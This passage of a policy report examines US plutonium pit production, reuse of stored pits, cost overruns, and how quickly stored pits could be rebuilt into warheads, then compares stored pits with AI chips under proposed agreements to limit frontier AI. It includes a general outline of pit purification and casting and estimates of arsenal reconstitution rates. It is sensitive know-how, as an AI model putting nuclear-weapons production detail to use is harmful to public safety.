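For at least their first decade, the factories would make pits for these two warheads rather than replacements for existing ones. Spaulding concludes that the choice of warheads creates the demand for pits, whatever officials say about ageing. The timetable supports this conclusion, but the W87-1 would replace a warhead that has an old pit, so building it would also lower the average age of the pits in the arsenal.

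### New pits from old plutonium

Both factories will recycle plutonium from the old pits at Pantex, so the stored pits are both spare parts and raw material.

To purify the old metal, workers can first turn it into a compound that flakes apart. They then use an electric current in molten salt to separate the plutonium from most of the impurities, and dissolve the leftover salts in acid to recover more plutonium. Next they add the right amount of gallium, melt the alloy and cast two half-shells close to their final size.

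Machining the half-shells is difficult because plutonium shavings can catch fire in air and the heat of cutting can change the metal's crystal structure. After welding the halves together, workers add the outer metal layers and the non-nuclear parts. The salts, acids, rags and tools become radioactive waste.

The United States has enough old plutonium to make new pits for many years. If each new pit contained the average of 3.3 kilograms and the factories lost no metal, making 80 pits a year would take about 264 kilograms of plutonium, or about 80 old pits. At that rate, the strategic reserve would last 50 to 60 years if it holds 4,000 to 5,000 pits. The surplus pits would last much longer, but the government has promised not to use them in weapons.

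Taking the old pits apart could be a bottleneck. By 2019, the Los Alamos line that dismantles surplus pits had never processed more than 242 kilograms of plutonium in a year, slightly less than the amount in 80 new pits.

Recycling and reuse need not compete much for pits, because a corroded pit or one of an obsolete design can still be good raw material. NNSA could melt down those pits and keep the best-preserved modern ones whole, but it has not published a plan to divide them this way.

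### Why NNSA wants new pits

Jill Hruby, then the head of NNSA, argued for new pits in the Senate and at a conference on consecutive days in April 2024. She told senators that without new pits for the W93, NNSA would have to reuse old ones. Reuse would introduce "some uncertainty", she said, but more importantly, it "limits what else we can do in our stockpile" (Leone 2024, *Sea-launched cruise missile is NNSA unfunded priority; warhead other than W80-4 possible*).

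The uncertainty concerns both ageing and how an old pit would behave in a different primary, and new safety requirements add to it. Insensitive explosive delivers less energy for its size than conventional explosive, so designers often cannot just swap one for the other around the same pit. Spaulding accepts this when discussing why the W78 is hard to refurbish with insensitive explosive. The same problem applies to many of the pits at Pantex, since most American pits were designed for conventional explosive.

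Hruby did not explain what reuse would prevent. She probably meant that suitable pits are scarce. If NNSA puts a pit into a W93, it can't use that pit to replace a faulty one in another warhead or keep it for a future design. This would be a good reason for caution if NNSA had a few hundred suitable pits, but not if it had several thousand.

If the government did plan, as reported, to give reactor companies about 1,500 pits from the reserve, then at least part of the government did not consider every reserve pit worth keeping. However, those pits may have been ones that no modern warhead could use.

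In her conference speech *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Remarks at Strategic Weapons in the 21st Century* (2024), Hruby argued that the United States will need to make pits as long as it has nuclear weapons. The longer it waits, she said, the larger its first factories will have to be.

Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose NNSA had to replace the pits in all 3,748 warheads of the 2023 stockpile by 2074, when the youngest will be 85 years old. It would need to make about 96 a year if it started in 2035, or about 129 if it started in 2045. If pits last 100 years, the deadline moves to 2089 and the rates fall to about 69 and 85 a year. A smaller stockpile or pit reuse would reduce them further. Hruby is right that delay has a downside, but how large it is depends on how long pits last.

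### Old pits for up to half of the W93s

NNSA already plans to reuse many old pits. In written testimony for the same Senate hearing, Hruby said up to half of the W93s would have old pits, according to the Los Alamos Study Group's *Los Alamos to make plutonium cores ("pits") for new ICBM* (2024). The group calls these pits "recycled", but Hruby was describing pit reuse.

The reason was the schedule. Hruby told the senators that Savannah River would not be ready in time to supply pits for every W93. In her speech she said the factory should reach its full rate by about 2035, in time for the later half of W93 production, so the old pits would presumably go into the earlier half.

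In their foreword to Spaulding's report, Garwin and von Hippel ask why NNSA would reuse old pits in only half of the warheads. It is a good question, since a pit safe and reliable enough for the first W93 should be good enough for the last. NNSA's answer has to be about numbers or flexibility, because it could hardly defend putting pits it thought inadequate into half of a major warhead programme.

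The Los Alamos Study Group offers another explanation. It thinks NNSA wants to cut W93 pit production short so that Savannah River can move on to later warheads. If so, reuse would leave NNSA fewer good old pits to choose from but give it more freedom to make new ones.

Spaulding argues that reuse could supply pits for far more of the W93s and make the second factory unnecessary for now. The main precedent is the W89, which also paired old pits with insensitive explosive, but nobody outside the government knows how many of those pits are left.

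Spaulding also points out that many more of the existing pits are suited to conventional explosive, which the Navy has long accepted on its submarines. Trident warheads sit around the fuel of the missile's third stage, which can itself explode, so insensitive explosive adds less safety there than on a bomber. Using these pits would require a different W93, however, because NNSA has decided that the warhead will have insensitive explosive. That would still make it safer to build, transport and take apart. Congress could reasonably decide to give up this extra safety to avoid building a new factory.

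Every delay at Savannah River makes NNSA more dependent on old pits. If the pit factory there opens several years after 2035, NNSA will have to reuse pits in more than half of the W93s, make some of the new pits at Los Alamos, or deliver the warheads late.

### Whether the W87-1 needs new pits

In a 2018 report quoted by Spaulding, NNSA also wrote that the W87-1 could "deploy with a re-used pit" if unforeseen circumstances required it. NNSA has since planned to use only new pits. The quotation shows that the designers thought reuse was possible, but not which pits they had in mind or how many warheads those pits could supply. Livermore was still working with the production plants in 2020 to "broaden pit reuse options".

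Critics of the W87-1 mainly argue that the country doesn't need it. The Air Force has 400 missiles in silos, each with one warhead, and about 540 W87-0s. It could retire the W78 and put a W87-0 on every missile, with about 140 left over. The W87-0 already has the modern safety features that NNSA wants, and the Air Force plans to arm the first Sentinel missiles with it.

One objection is that every land-based missile would then carry the same type of warhead, so a single fault could disable them all. The Pentagon has traditionally wanted two types for this reason. Spaulding replies that the W87-1 would be a weak safeguard because it is so similar to the W87-0. It would indeed offer little protection against a fault in the shared design, but it would offer more against ageing or a manufacturing mistake because it would have newly made parts. The stock of 140 spares would also shrink if NNSA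 took some apart for inspection and could not rebuild them.

The number of W87-1 pits that NNSA needs depends on how many warheads each missile should carry. About 450 would provide one for each of the Air Force's 450 silos, 50 of which are empty but ready for use. Garwin and von Hippel give a figure of 800, which they attribute to a wish to keep the option of putting three warheads on each missile. Arming 400 missiles this way would take 1,200 warheads. The 540 existing W87-0s and 800 W87-1s would total 1,340, leaving 140 spares. With 800 W87-1s, each missile could also carry two new warheads without using any W87-0s.

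The difference matters a great deal for the factories.

| Pits made each year | Time to make 450 | Time to make 800 |
|---|---|---|
| 30, the original plan for Los Alamos | 15 years | 27 years |
| 60, the new target for Los Alamos | 8 years | 13 years |
| 80, the rate that the law requires | 6 years | 10 years |

If Los Alamos reached 30 pits a year in 2028, it could make enough for one warhead per silo by the early 2040s and 800 by the mid-2050s. Spaulding and Asplund conclude that the land-based force needs no new warheads unless the government wants to load more warheads onto its missiles, which New START no longer prevents. Garwin and von Hippel think loading more would be dangerous, because an enemy could destroy two or three warheads by hitting one silo, and a president would be under more pressure to launch the missiles before they were hit.

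A government that disagreed and wanted the extra warheads would have a much stronger case for new pits, because it could not rely on the W87-0s alone and spare pits of that type are limited. The dispute over the W87-1 is therefore mostly about the size of the land-based force, and only partly about whether old pits work.

### What Los Alamos has produced

Los Alamos made nine complete W87-1 development pits in 2023 and partly built five more. In October 2024 NNSA announced the first pit fit for the stockpile. A year later it had announced no others, and a spokesman told The Washington Times (2025) that the agency could not say whether it had met the legal quota, because the answer was classified.

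Los Alamos probably did not make the 10 pits the law required in 2024 or the 20 it required in 2025. The requirement for 2026 was 30. NNSA had publicised the first pit widely, but in April 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright told a House subcommittee that Los Alamos had "just begun" production (Salem, 2026, *EnergySec: Los Alamos "actually manufacturing pits"*).

The laboratory is making pits during the day and installing equipment in the same building at night. The building, which opened in 1978, also houses the line for surplus plutonium and a programme that makes power sources for spacecraft. The director has said that the laboratory may not be able to make more than 30 pits a year without more equipment.

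NNSA nevertheless raised its target. On 11 February 2026 Dave Beck, the deputy administrator in charge of weapons programmes, sent the laboratories and plants a memo with objectives for the end of 2028. The Los Alamos Study Group published the part on pits from a leaked copy. Beck wanted changes to the Los Alamos building that would "enable production of 100 pits" and achieve a sustained rate of at least 60 a year. Los Alamos was also to qualify a pit designed for easier manufacturing, another type of pit, or both. Until its own factory was working, Savannah River would help Los Alamos.

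The group pointed out that the wording is ambiguous. Beck might have meant 100 pits a year or 100 in total, and might have wanted the rate of 60 by 2028 or only the preparations for it. Wright's testimony two months later makes a total of 100 more likely. Salem reported that Wright's goals were 100 pits during the current administration, which ends in January 2029, and 80 a year by 2030. Savannah River will not be making pits by then, so Los Alamos, which NNSA had planned to equip for 30 a year, would have to make almost all of the 80.

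Beck also wanted NNSA to approve the process, equipment and staff for making new pits, and then accept the pits without evaluating each one separately. Factories commonly work this way once they have made enough of a product to know that the process is consistent. Los Alamos has made very few W87-1 pits, so the laboratories would have little experience to rely on at first. Old pits from Rocky Flats came off a production line that had made thousands, but Los Alamos would still examine each one before reusing it.

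None of the memo's objectives for pits mentions reuse. This is surprising because the memo was about delivering weapons sooner, and two years earlier NNSA had planned to use old pits in up to half of the W93s. That plan may still be in effect, since the W93 would enter production well after 2028.

### The price of the second factory

In 2018 NNSA estimated that converting the fuel plant at Savannah River into a pit factory would cost $1.8 billion to $4.6 billion. By 2021 the range was $6.9 billion to $11.1 billion, and by 2024 it was $18 billion to $25 billion. In October 2026 NNSA set a formal baseline of $23.5 billion for the main building, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026). If the factory made 50 pits a year for 50 years, construction of that building alone would cost $9.4 million per pit.

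Part of the difficulty is that none of the building's 598 rooms is large enough for the whole production line. Conveyors and lifts will have to carry plutonium between floors and through the existing thick concrete walls. Contractors first had to remove more than 2,500 tons of equipment that nobody had ever used.

NNSA's management of the project made its cost harder to predict. The Department of Energy normally requires 90 percent of a design to be complete before it sets a baseline. In October 2024 NNSA lowered this to 60 percent for the main building and allowed construction to start before setting a baseline. Bureaucracy Times' *The Design Standard NNSA Lowered to Keep Its Plutonium Factory on Schedule* (2026), a blog post based on GAO's findings, adds that the contractor still fell behind, with the final design review slipping from March to September 2026. Officials told GAO that the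 September 2035 completion date might slip too. Hruby had expected NNSA to finish construction in 2032.

NNSA's other large projects have similar problems. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) found that their combined cost overruns had grown from $2.1 billion to $4.8 billion since GAO's 2023 review, and their combined delays from 9 years to 30. These totals presumably leave out most of the increase at Savannah River, because that project had no baseline at the time.

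In 2024 Hruby put the cost of acquiring the whole production capability at $28 billion to $37 billion. She defended it by comparing it with two new reactors at the Vogtle power station in Georgia, which had cost $34 billion, and said it was naive to expect one-of-a-kind plutonium projects to be much cheaper. The comparison makes the new estimate more believable than the old ones. It also means that NNSA based its 2018 choice of Savannah River on an unrealistic price.

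NNSA has not published a comparable estimate for reusing old pits. Reuse would almost certainly cost less than a second factory in the short term, even counting the experiments needed to certify the warheads. The long-term comparison is less clear, because a country that intends to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely will eventually need new pits.

### The court case and the withheld review

In 2024 a federal judge in South Carolina, Mary Geiger Lewis, ruled that NNSA had broken environmental law when it adopted the two-site plan. NNSA had to study the programme as a whole, including transport and waste. The ruling forced NNSA to reopen its comparison of ways to make new pits, though Lewis did not question the need for them.

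NNSA published a draft of the new study in April 2026. The Department of Energy's *DOE/EIS-0573* (2026), the notice announcing the draft, says that it covers production at the rate Congress requires, and potentially at other reasonable rates, using one site or several. The notice does not mention reuse. Critics consider the comparison between reusing old pits and making new ones the most important, because a study of where to make 80 pits a year cannot establish whether the country needs to make that many.

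In August 2025 the deputy energy secretary, James Danly, ordered a "special study" of pit production. He wrote that he was "increasingly concerned" about NNSA's ability to deliver, according to Salem (2025), *DOE deputy secretary 'concerned,' orders plutonium special study in letter to NNSA*. The Department of Energy's internal oversight office had 120 days to examine NNSA's leadership and management, and individual projects at the two sites, Axios reported in *Energy Department orders "special" investigation of plutonium pit problems* (2025).

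The 120 days ended in December 2025. That month Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative John Garamendi asked the department to review the need for the programme as well as its management. In their letter, published by Warren's office, they complained that NNSA had given the public no evidence to justify the programme's size.

The department has not released the study. *Santa Fe nonprofit sues Trump administration over withheld plutonium pit study* (Horwath, 2026) reports that Nuclear Watch New Mexico sued for it in August 2026. The study, which is separate from the JASON summary on ageing, could show whether the department's own investigators believe the new targets and costs. It is less likely to show how many old pits NNSA could use instead, because Danly asked about management. Spaulding has urged Congress to order a separate study of reuse before paying for more production.

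## How quickly stored pits could become warheads again

If the United States wanted a larger arsenal, it would probably turn to stored pits only after its reserve of about 1,900 complete warheads and the perhaps 2,000 retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. Both kinds of warhead could return to service sooner than a stored pit. Strategists call rebuilding an arsenal from stored warheads and parts "reconstitution". The table ranks four states of warheads and their parts by the time and work needed to return them to service. Public estimates of the time seem to exist only for complete reserve warheads.

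| State | What it needs to return to service | Published time |
|---|---|---|
| Intact reserve warhead | Transport, in some cases fresh tritium and other short-lived parts, and a place on a missile or aircraft | Days to about four years, depending on what carries it |
| Retired warhead in the queue | New short-lived parts, and possibly refurbishment | None |
| Stored pit whose canned subassembly NNSA has kept | Checks on both, new explosive, electronics, tritium and assembly at Pantex | None |
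| Plutonium converted to oxide or waste | Conversion back to metal and a new pit, then everything a stored pit needs | None |

### Complete warheads

Bombers are the quickest to load. According to excerpts from the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Posture Review* (2002), extra bombs could come out of storage in days or weeks, while adding warheads to land-based missiles could take up to a year for each squadron. *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists (Knox, 2026), estimates that the United States could add 480 weapons to its bombers in a few weeks, about 950 to its submarines in six months and 400 to its land-based missiles in several years. A report described by The Washington Times (2025) estimated three to four years for the land-based missiles.

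The old and new figures for land-based missiles agree fairly well. The Air Force has nine squadrons, three at each of three bases, so converting the whole force would take three years if each base converted one squadron a year. The delay comes from factors other than the warheads. Knox blames a shortage of facilities and workers, and The War Zone's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean* adds that some missiles would need a new front section able to carry several warheads.

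The timeline for retired warheads is harder to judge. According to the Defense Department's handbook on nuclear weapons, Navy and Air Force technicians replace most short-lived parts at military bases. A retired warhead that needed only those parts might therefore never have to go to Pantex, but one that had missed an upgrade probably would. NNSA already returns a few retired warheads to the stockpile, so a procedure exists. The first warheads would probably be ready within months and all 2,000 only after some years, but no official has published a figure.

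### Pits and powder

A stored pit would return to service fastest in the type of warhead it came from, with the same type of canned subassembly, because the old nuclear tests would still apply. The B61-13 bomb is the nearest recent parallel. According to Kristensen and colleagues, it uses a modified version of the nuclear package from the older B61-7, so it presumably has an old pit. NNSA says Y-12 manufactured and accepted the bomb's canned subassemblies in less than two years.

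That was a favourable case because Y-12 had just made similar subassemblies for the B61-12 and used the same production methods. The two years also cover only one component, and NNSA did not say how many units it made, so the announcement gives no yearly rate.

Official goals from the past suggest a somewhat longer time. John Gordon, then the head of NNSA, told senators that the agency wanted to be able to start producing a new warhead about five years after deciding to develop it (Gordon 2002, *US Congressional Testimony, February 2002*). For a minor fix to an existing warhead, it wanted a plan within one year and the first production in about three. NNSA has not come close to the five-year goal. The government chose the W87-1 in 2018 and expects to start building it in fiscal 2031 or 2032, although that warhead also has to wait for new pits. A few years therefore seems a reasonable guess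 for returning a stored pit to its old warhead design, and considerably longer for using it in a different one.

Plutonium oxide would take the longest to turn back into warheads because a factory would have to make it into new pits. The international estimate of one to three weeks for this step covers only a single weapon. For a whole arsenal, the factory's yearly output matters much more. Old pits that the government plans to melt down would be only slightly faster to reuse than oxide, since both have to wait for the same casting and machining equipment. Plutonium diluted and buried in New Mexico would also have to be dug up and purified, and nobody seems to have published an estimate of how long that would take.

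### Fifty years of production in storage

NNSA's planned rate is at least 80 new pits a year. If the strategic reserve holds 4,000 to 5,000 pits, it equals 50 to 63 years of production at that rate:

4,000 ÷ 80 = 50 years

5,000 ÷ 80 = 62.5 years

The same reserve equals 133 to 167 years of production at the 30 pits a year that NNSA first planned for Los Alamos. Rocky Flats could have made that many pits in four or five years. The reserve is so valuable because the United States makes new pits so slowly, and it would be less valuable if the new factories worked well.

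The estimate of the reserve is also old. In 2002, Oleg Bukharin, a researcher at Princeton University, used a figure of about 5,000 pits in *A Breakdown of Breakout* but gave no source for it. He assumed that pits last 40 to 60 years and that many would become unusable from about 2020. Later studies of ageing were more optimistic, so the reserve has probably remained usable longer than he expected.

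Not every pit in the reserve would suit a modern warhead. If only a quarter did, the usable reserve would be 1,000 to 1,250 pits, or 13 to 16 years of production. That is a little less than the 17 years between NNSA's choice of Savannah River in 2018 and the planned completion of the factory there in 2035.

### How fast Pantex could assemble warheads

Pantex could turn a reserve equal to 50 years of pit production into warheads in much less than 50 years, but its assembly capacity would limit the pace. In 2002 the Department of Defense wrote that the weapons complex could refurbish or dismantle roughly 350 weapons a year, or about 600 if NNSA got the money it wanted. Building 4,000 to 5,000 warheads would take Pantex 11 to 14 years at 350 a year, or seven to eight years at 600. Both estimates assume that Pantex does no other work, but it also has to maintain the warheads already in service.

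Bukharin estimated that Pantex could assemble 3,500 warheads a year in an emergency, which would use up the reserve in little more than a year. He reasoned that assembly is dismantlement in reverse, and an official plan had put the plant's capacity for dismantlement alone at 3,500 to 4,500. He added another 500 a year from a smaller facility in Nevada.

This is almost certainly too high now. The official plan dated from March 1999, and that year Pantex introduced the safety process that ended work on several warheads in one room. Bukharin also counted 60 bays and 13 cells, whereas GAO later counted 37 bays and 10 cells that Pantex could use for nuclear explosive work. In an emergency, the government might accept more risk and return to the old methods. Even then, a more believable ceiling would be the 2,000 warhead operations a year that Bukharin gives for the Cold War. At that rate, the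 reserve would take two to two and a half years.

### The other parts

Each warhead would also need a secondary. In 2002 the Department of Defense expected Y-12 to take at least seven or eight years to regain the ability to make a complete one. Y-12 can now deliver canned subassemblies on time, as its B61-13 work shows. But for 20 years it depended on a limited stock of an alloy for radiation cases, which enclose essential components inside the weapon. NNSA approved new production of the alloy only in November 2026. Until then, the United States could have run out of alloy for new cases while it still had thousands of pits. Canned subassemblies kept from old warheads reduce this problem if they have aged well.

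Tritium supply also limits how quickly pits could become warheads again. In their foreword to Spaulding's report, Garwin and von Hippel write that boosting, which uses tritium, raises the energy of a primary from the equivalent of hundreds of tons of chemical explosive to about ten thousand tons. A modern warhead therefore needs both tritium and a pit, and because tritium decays, a larger arsenal needs a larger continuing supply. Gordon told senators that NNSA had to make sure that neither tritium nor transport delayed the loading of reserve warheads. That goal applied to complete warheads, not to thousands of newly assembled ones. Bukharin expected both the United States and Russia to have enough tritium for a year of emergency production, but thought that a shortage of tritium or non-nuclear parts could stop a longer effort lasting several years.

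He considered electronics and mechanical parts the easiest to obtain, since a country can store them, buy them or strip them from retired warheads. The millions of parts at Pantex support his view, though batteries and neutron generators, which help start the chain reaction, wear out and need regular replacement. The United States can also readily make new high explosive, but how much its plants could make in a year is not public.

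NNSA is trying to remove several of these limits by building new plants. GAO reported in 2026 that eight of the agency's major construction projects were on hold, were being redesigned, had design problems, or were still being assessed for how such problems would affect their costs and schedules.

### Missiles and bombers

Extra warheads are of little use without missiles or aircraft to carry them. Knox gives the number of warheads now deployed and the number available with the reserve. The last column shows the maximum loads, derived from Knox's figures for each type of missile and aircraft.

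| Carrier | Deployed now | Deployed and reserve | Maximum load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 bombers | 300 | 780 | 1,128 |
| 14 submarines with 280 missile tubes | 970 | 1,920 | 2,240 |
| 400 land-based missiles | 400 | 800 | 1,200 |
| Total | 1,670 | 3,500 | 4,568 |

If every reserve warhead were loaded onto a missile or bomber, there would still be room for about 1,070 more. The 2,000 retired warheads would be more than enough to fill that room without using any stored pits.

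The maximum is a rough figure. Some submarines and bombers are always under repair, and a land-based missile can carry three W78s but only one W87. However, the Navy could make room for another 448 warheads, at eight per missile, by reopening the four tubes it disabled on each submarine to comply with New START. The War Zone puts a submarine missile's capacity at up to 14 warheads, depending on the type, though such a heavy load shortens the missile's range.

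With today's forces, stored pits are mainly insurance in case a type of warhead fails. They would matter much more for rearmament if the United States gave up most of its stored warheads, and some strategists have proposed something close to that.

### Virtual arsenals

The proposal rests on the idea that the ability to rebuild nuclear weapons can itself deter an enemy. Ford (2010), in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, traces this idea to the beginning of the nuclear age, and its place in modern disarmament debates to Jonathan Schell's 1984 book *The Abolition*. In the 1990s the American analyst Michael Mazarr developed it under the name "virtual nuclear arsenals", in which countries would keep the parts and expertise but no assembled weapons. A government that secretly built a few bombs would gain little, because its rivals would soon have bombs too.

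Bukharin applied this reasoning to pits. In his example, the United States and Russia each cut their forces to 500 deployed warheads, and the United States also eliminates its stored warheads and pits. Russia, which can make new pits, could then have 2,500 warheads within a year, while the United States could add only a few hundred. If the United States kept 2,000 pits, it could match the Russian increase. Bukharin thought that Russia would find these pits less threatening than the thousands of complete warheads that Washington was planning to store.

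Critics usually reply that countries able to rebuild their warheads would race to do so in a crisis. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 2009 that in a world without nuclear weapons, many countries would have plans to rebuild them at short notice. Each would fear finishing second, and whichever finished first would be tempted to use its advantage.

How quickly stored pits could become warheads again depends largely on how fast the assembly plant works. A country with 500 warheads that could assemble 350 a year would need about 17 months to double its force, which would give its rival time to notice and respond. At 3,500 a year it would need less than two months, and Schelling's fear would be much more realistic. The official American rates are closer to the slow case. But no foreign inspectors watch Pantex, so a rival would have to rely on its own intelligence for warning.

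Bukharin also wanted both countries to close their large assembly plants and keep only small ones. In the United States, this would have left the Nevada facility, which he thought could assemble about 500 warheads a year. At that rate, turning 2,000 pits back into warheads would have taken four years. A treaty could therefore slow rearmament a good deal by limiting assembly rooms, even if it left every pit intact. Large buildings are also easier to find and monitor than pits.

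The history of US pits gives limited support to either side. The United States made deep cuts while keeping thousands of pits, but it also kept thousands of complete warheads, and officials relied on those. In February 2002 a senior Pentagon official, Douglas Feith, defended this to senators by saying that the country would need nearly a decade to produce a new warhead. The Obama administration hoped to store fewer warheads once it had restored the weapons factories, according to a passage quoted in *Hedging Nuclear Deterrence* (2014). Neither administration proposed relying on stored pits instead of stored warheads, so Bukharin's exchange has not been tried.

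No one has raced to put stored pits back into warheads. When New START expired in February 2026, the immediate fear was about complete warheads. Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated the treaty for the United States, told senators that Russia could load stored warheads "very rapidly" (Breaking Defense, 2026). She wanted both countries to keep to the old limits for another year to prevent a race to load more. Turning pits back into warheads would take too long to matter in the first months of such a race, but it could matter if the race went on for years.

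### Russia's working factories

Stored pits matter much less to Russia. Bukharin wrote that Russian pits lasted only about 10 to 15 years, apparently because their casings did not fully protect the plutonium from corrosion. Russia therefore had to keep remaking pits and had no large reserve. By these figures, a Russian pit stored today would need replacing by about 2041, while an American one might last many more decades.

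Bukharin estimated that Russia could make at most 2,000 pits a year. He assumed that the Soviet Union had about 40,000 warheads in the 1980s and that their pits lasted ten years, so two plants would have had to make 4,000 replacements a year. He halved that figure because one of the plants had reportedly since stopped weapons work. Every number here is uncertain, and Bukharin thought the real capacity was probably several hundred a year. Russia would need two to two and a half years to make as many pits as the American reserve holds at 2,000 a year, or 13 to 17 years at 300 a year.

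An agreement to destroy stored pits would thus set the United States back far more than Russia unless it also limited the factories. In 2008 the US defence and energy secretaries said the United States was the only recognised nuclear weapon state unable to produce a new warhead, and the National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American think tank, says this is still true. The complaint is fair about making pits in quantity, but the United States has delivered large numbers of refurbished warheads since 2008 by using the pits it already had.

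Analysts disagree about how much Russia's factories would help it now. An article in War on the Rocks argues that Russia has no meaningful advantage after New START. Knox estimates that Russia could add 1,114 warheads from storage to its long-range forces, fewer than the United States could. He also cites a 2019 US intelligence statement that Russia can process thousands of warheads a year. Processing includes routine rebuilding, which short-lived warheads need often, so a busy factory may have little spare capacity for new ones. Russia would also need missiles to carry the extra warheads. In Bukharin's scenario for 2015, it could make 2,000 extra warheads in a year but had room for only about 500.

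## Storing AI chips compared with storing pits

AI chips, like pits, are hard to make, and some proposals to limit advanced AI raise a similar question about whether to store or destroy them. Companies use these specialised processors by the thousand to train and run AI models. Several proposals would put the chips under monitoring, often in a limited number of facilities, and at least one would get rid of them. No published source seems to compare stored chips with stored pits, so the comparison here is this report's own.

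### What the proposals would do with the chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed scheme. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans large training runs and tracks the chips needed for them.

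Each country would have 120 days to put every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, into a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Big data centres could stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a shared site and use them remotely. The chips would still belong to their owners.

Companies could keep running existing models. They could also train new ones using up to 10²² arithmetic operations without approval, or up to 10²⁴ with the consent of American and Chinese inspectors. The upper limit is about a third of the computation used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. If inspectors could not determine what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. Only these idle chips would be in storage as the pits at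 Pantex are.

The draft does not require countries to destroy their chips while they remain in the agreement and comply. Anyone who wanted to scrap chips would need supervision, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, either hand its large clusters and chipmaking equipment over to approved control abroad or make them permanently inoperable.

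These terms have changed little between versions. An earlier text, *Article V Chip Consolidation* from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, said that gathering the chips would make it easier to "destroy" them if a country kept violating the treaty. The November 2025 version says "disable" instead. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the same rules on gathering chips, switching them off, supervised destruction and withdrawal.

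Another proposal, Plan A, would also keep the chips in use. The AI Futures Project, which published it, describes it in *Early US policy priorities for AGI* as an agreement, mainly between the United States and China, to slow AI development using chip tracking and an international registry. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, data centres would have to register and admit inspectors, and their chips would eventually carry software that let either country halt them. Until that software was ready, the two countries could use cruder switches. Under the timetable in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the countries would reach an agreement in 2029, pause frontier development from 2035, and restart it in 2040.

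*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* goes further towards shared control. It proposes an international organisation that would concentrate most of the computing power for frontier AI in a few secure facilities and coordinate development there.

Krueger (2026) argues in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* that governments should destroy advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, under an international commitment that countries could check. Governments would compensate the companies and pay people who handed in unaccounted-for chips, perhaps well above the market price.

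### How soon the chips could return to forbidden use

A stored pit would probably take years to become part of a weapon again. A chip does not need rebuilding, but it does need power, cooling, networking and software, all of which it already has if it is running in a data centre.

Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach their training limit of 10²⁴ operations in less than three hours. A cluster of 10,000 would need a little over a day, and one of 1,000 about 12 days. They set the limit deliberately low, so a model trained up to it would not necessarily be dangerous. But the 100,000-chip cluster could complete a run 100 times larger in only about 12 days.

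Returning the chips to use would take longer if they were in a warehouse and their owner no longer had a data centre for them. Finke (2026) reports in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the shortest planned construction time for a one-gigawatt frontier data centre is 12 months.

| State of the chips | What their owner would still need | Time |
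|---|---|---|
| Running in a monitored data centre | A decision to break the rules | Hours to weeks for a forbidden training run |
| Switched off in a working data centre | Power, cooling and network connections | No published estimate |
| In a warehouse, with no data centre | A new facility | About 4 to 12 months at the fastest |
| Destroyed, with the factories still working | New chips | About 9 months to replace them all |
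| Destroyed, along with the factories | A new chip industry | Perhaps a decade or more |

The nine-month figure is a rough calculation. Gan assumes that the world's computing capacity doubles every six months. If so, factories are now adding about 12 percent of the existing stock each month and could replace all of it in about nine months at that rate. The last figure comes from Scher and colleagues, who give it as a possibility and don't show how they reached it.

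Destroying AI chips would gain little time if the factories kept working, because they could make replacements. In this respect chips are more like Russian pits, which working factories can replace, than American pits, which take a long time to make.

### Feature by feature

| Feature | Stored US pit | AI chip under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Almost none for over three decades | Large numbers, mostly from a few companies |
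| Use while stored | None | Running existing models and limited training |
| Work needed to return it to forbidden use | Assembly into a warhead with many other parts | None if it is already running |
| Useful life | Probably 85 years or more | A few years |
| Who knows how many there are | The US government | The owner's government and foreign inspectors |
| Destruction | Needs special plants and leaves plutonium | Needs supervision and leaves nothing comparable |

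An AI chip typically lasts only a few years, so a stockpile would lose its value unless the owner kept replacing the chips. The draft allows replacement, but lets the United States and China jointly limit yearly production so that nobody can build up a large surplus before leaving.

Better software could also make old chips more dangerous, whereas a pit can at best remain as useful as it was. According to Scher and colleagues, the computation needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. After five years at that pace, 100 chips could do what once took about 24,000. The draft restricts research partly for this reason.

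Chips also have many uses, whereas a pit in its existing form has only one. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) therefore considers it a mistake to apply arms-control counts and caps to AI, which it calls a "general-purpose enabling capability". This is a good objection to a simple limit on the number of chips, but a weaker one to the MIRI draft, which counts chips mainly to police how people use them.

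### Which pit experiences bear on chips

The Department of Energy meant pit storage at Pantex to be temporary, but the pits are still there. The MIRI agreement would have no end date and leaves open the exact conditions for lifting the restrictions. Finke looked at well-known agreements on weapons and the environment and found that they also lack specific criteria for ending them altogether. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the limits. The history of pit storage suggests that a deadline alone may not be enough, because the ten years that the department had analysed for Pantex ran out without a decision. Governments could agree at the start what will happen to the chips if they have made no decision by the deadline.

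Stored pits also attracted new uses, from the W89 warhead to reactor fuel. Chips would probably attract them faster, because the companies that own them lose money on idle equipment. The MIRI draft already allows exceptions to the training limit for work such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Either the United States or China could veto an exception, but the veto would not help if both wanted the economic benefits.

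Even the permitted uses could become dangerous. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that running existing models did not obviously contribute much to creating superintelligence. Models have become much more capable since then. Astral Codex Ten reports that the US government temporarily banned one, Claude Fable, out of concern that people could use it for hacking and terrorism. Negotiators drafting an agreement now would have to reassess which models companies could safely keep running.

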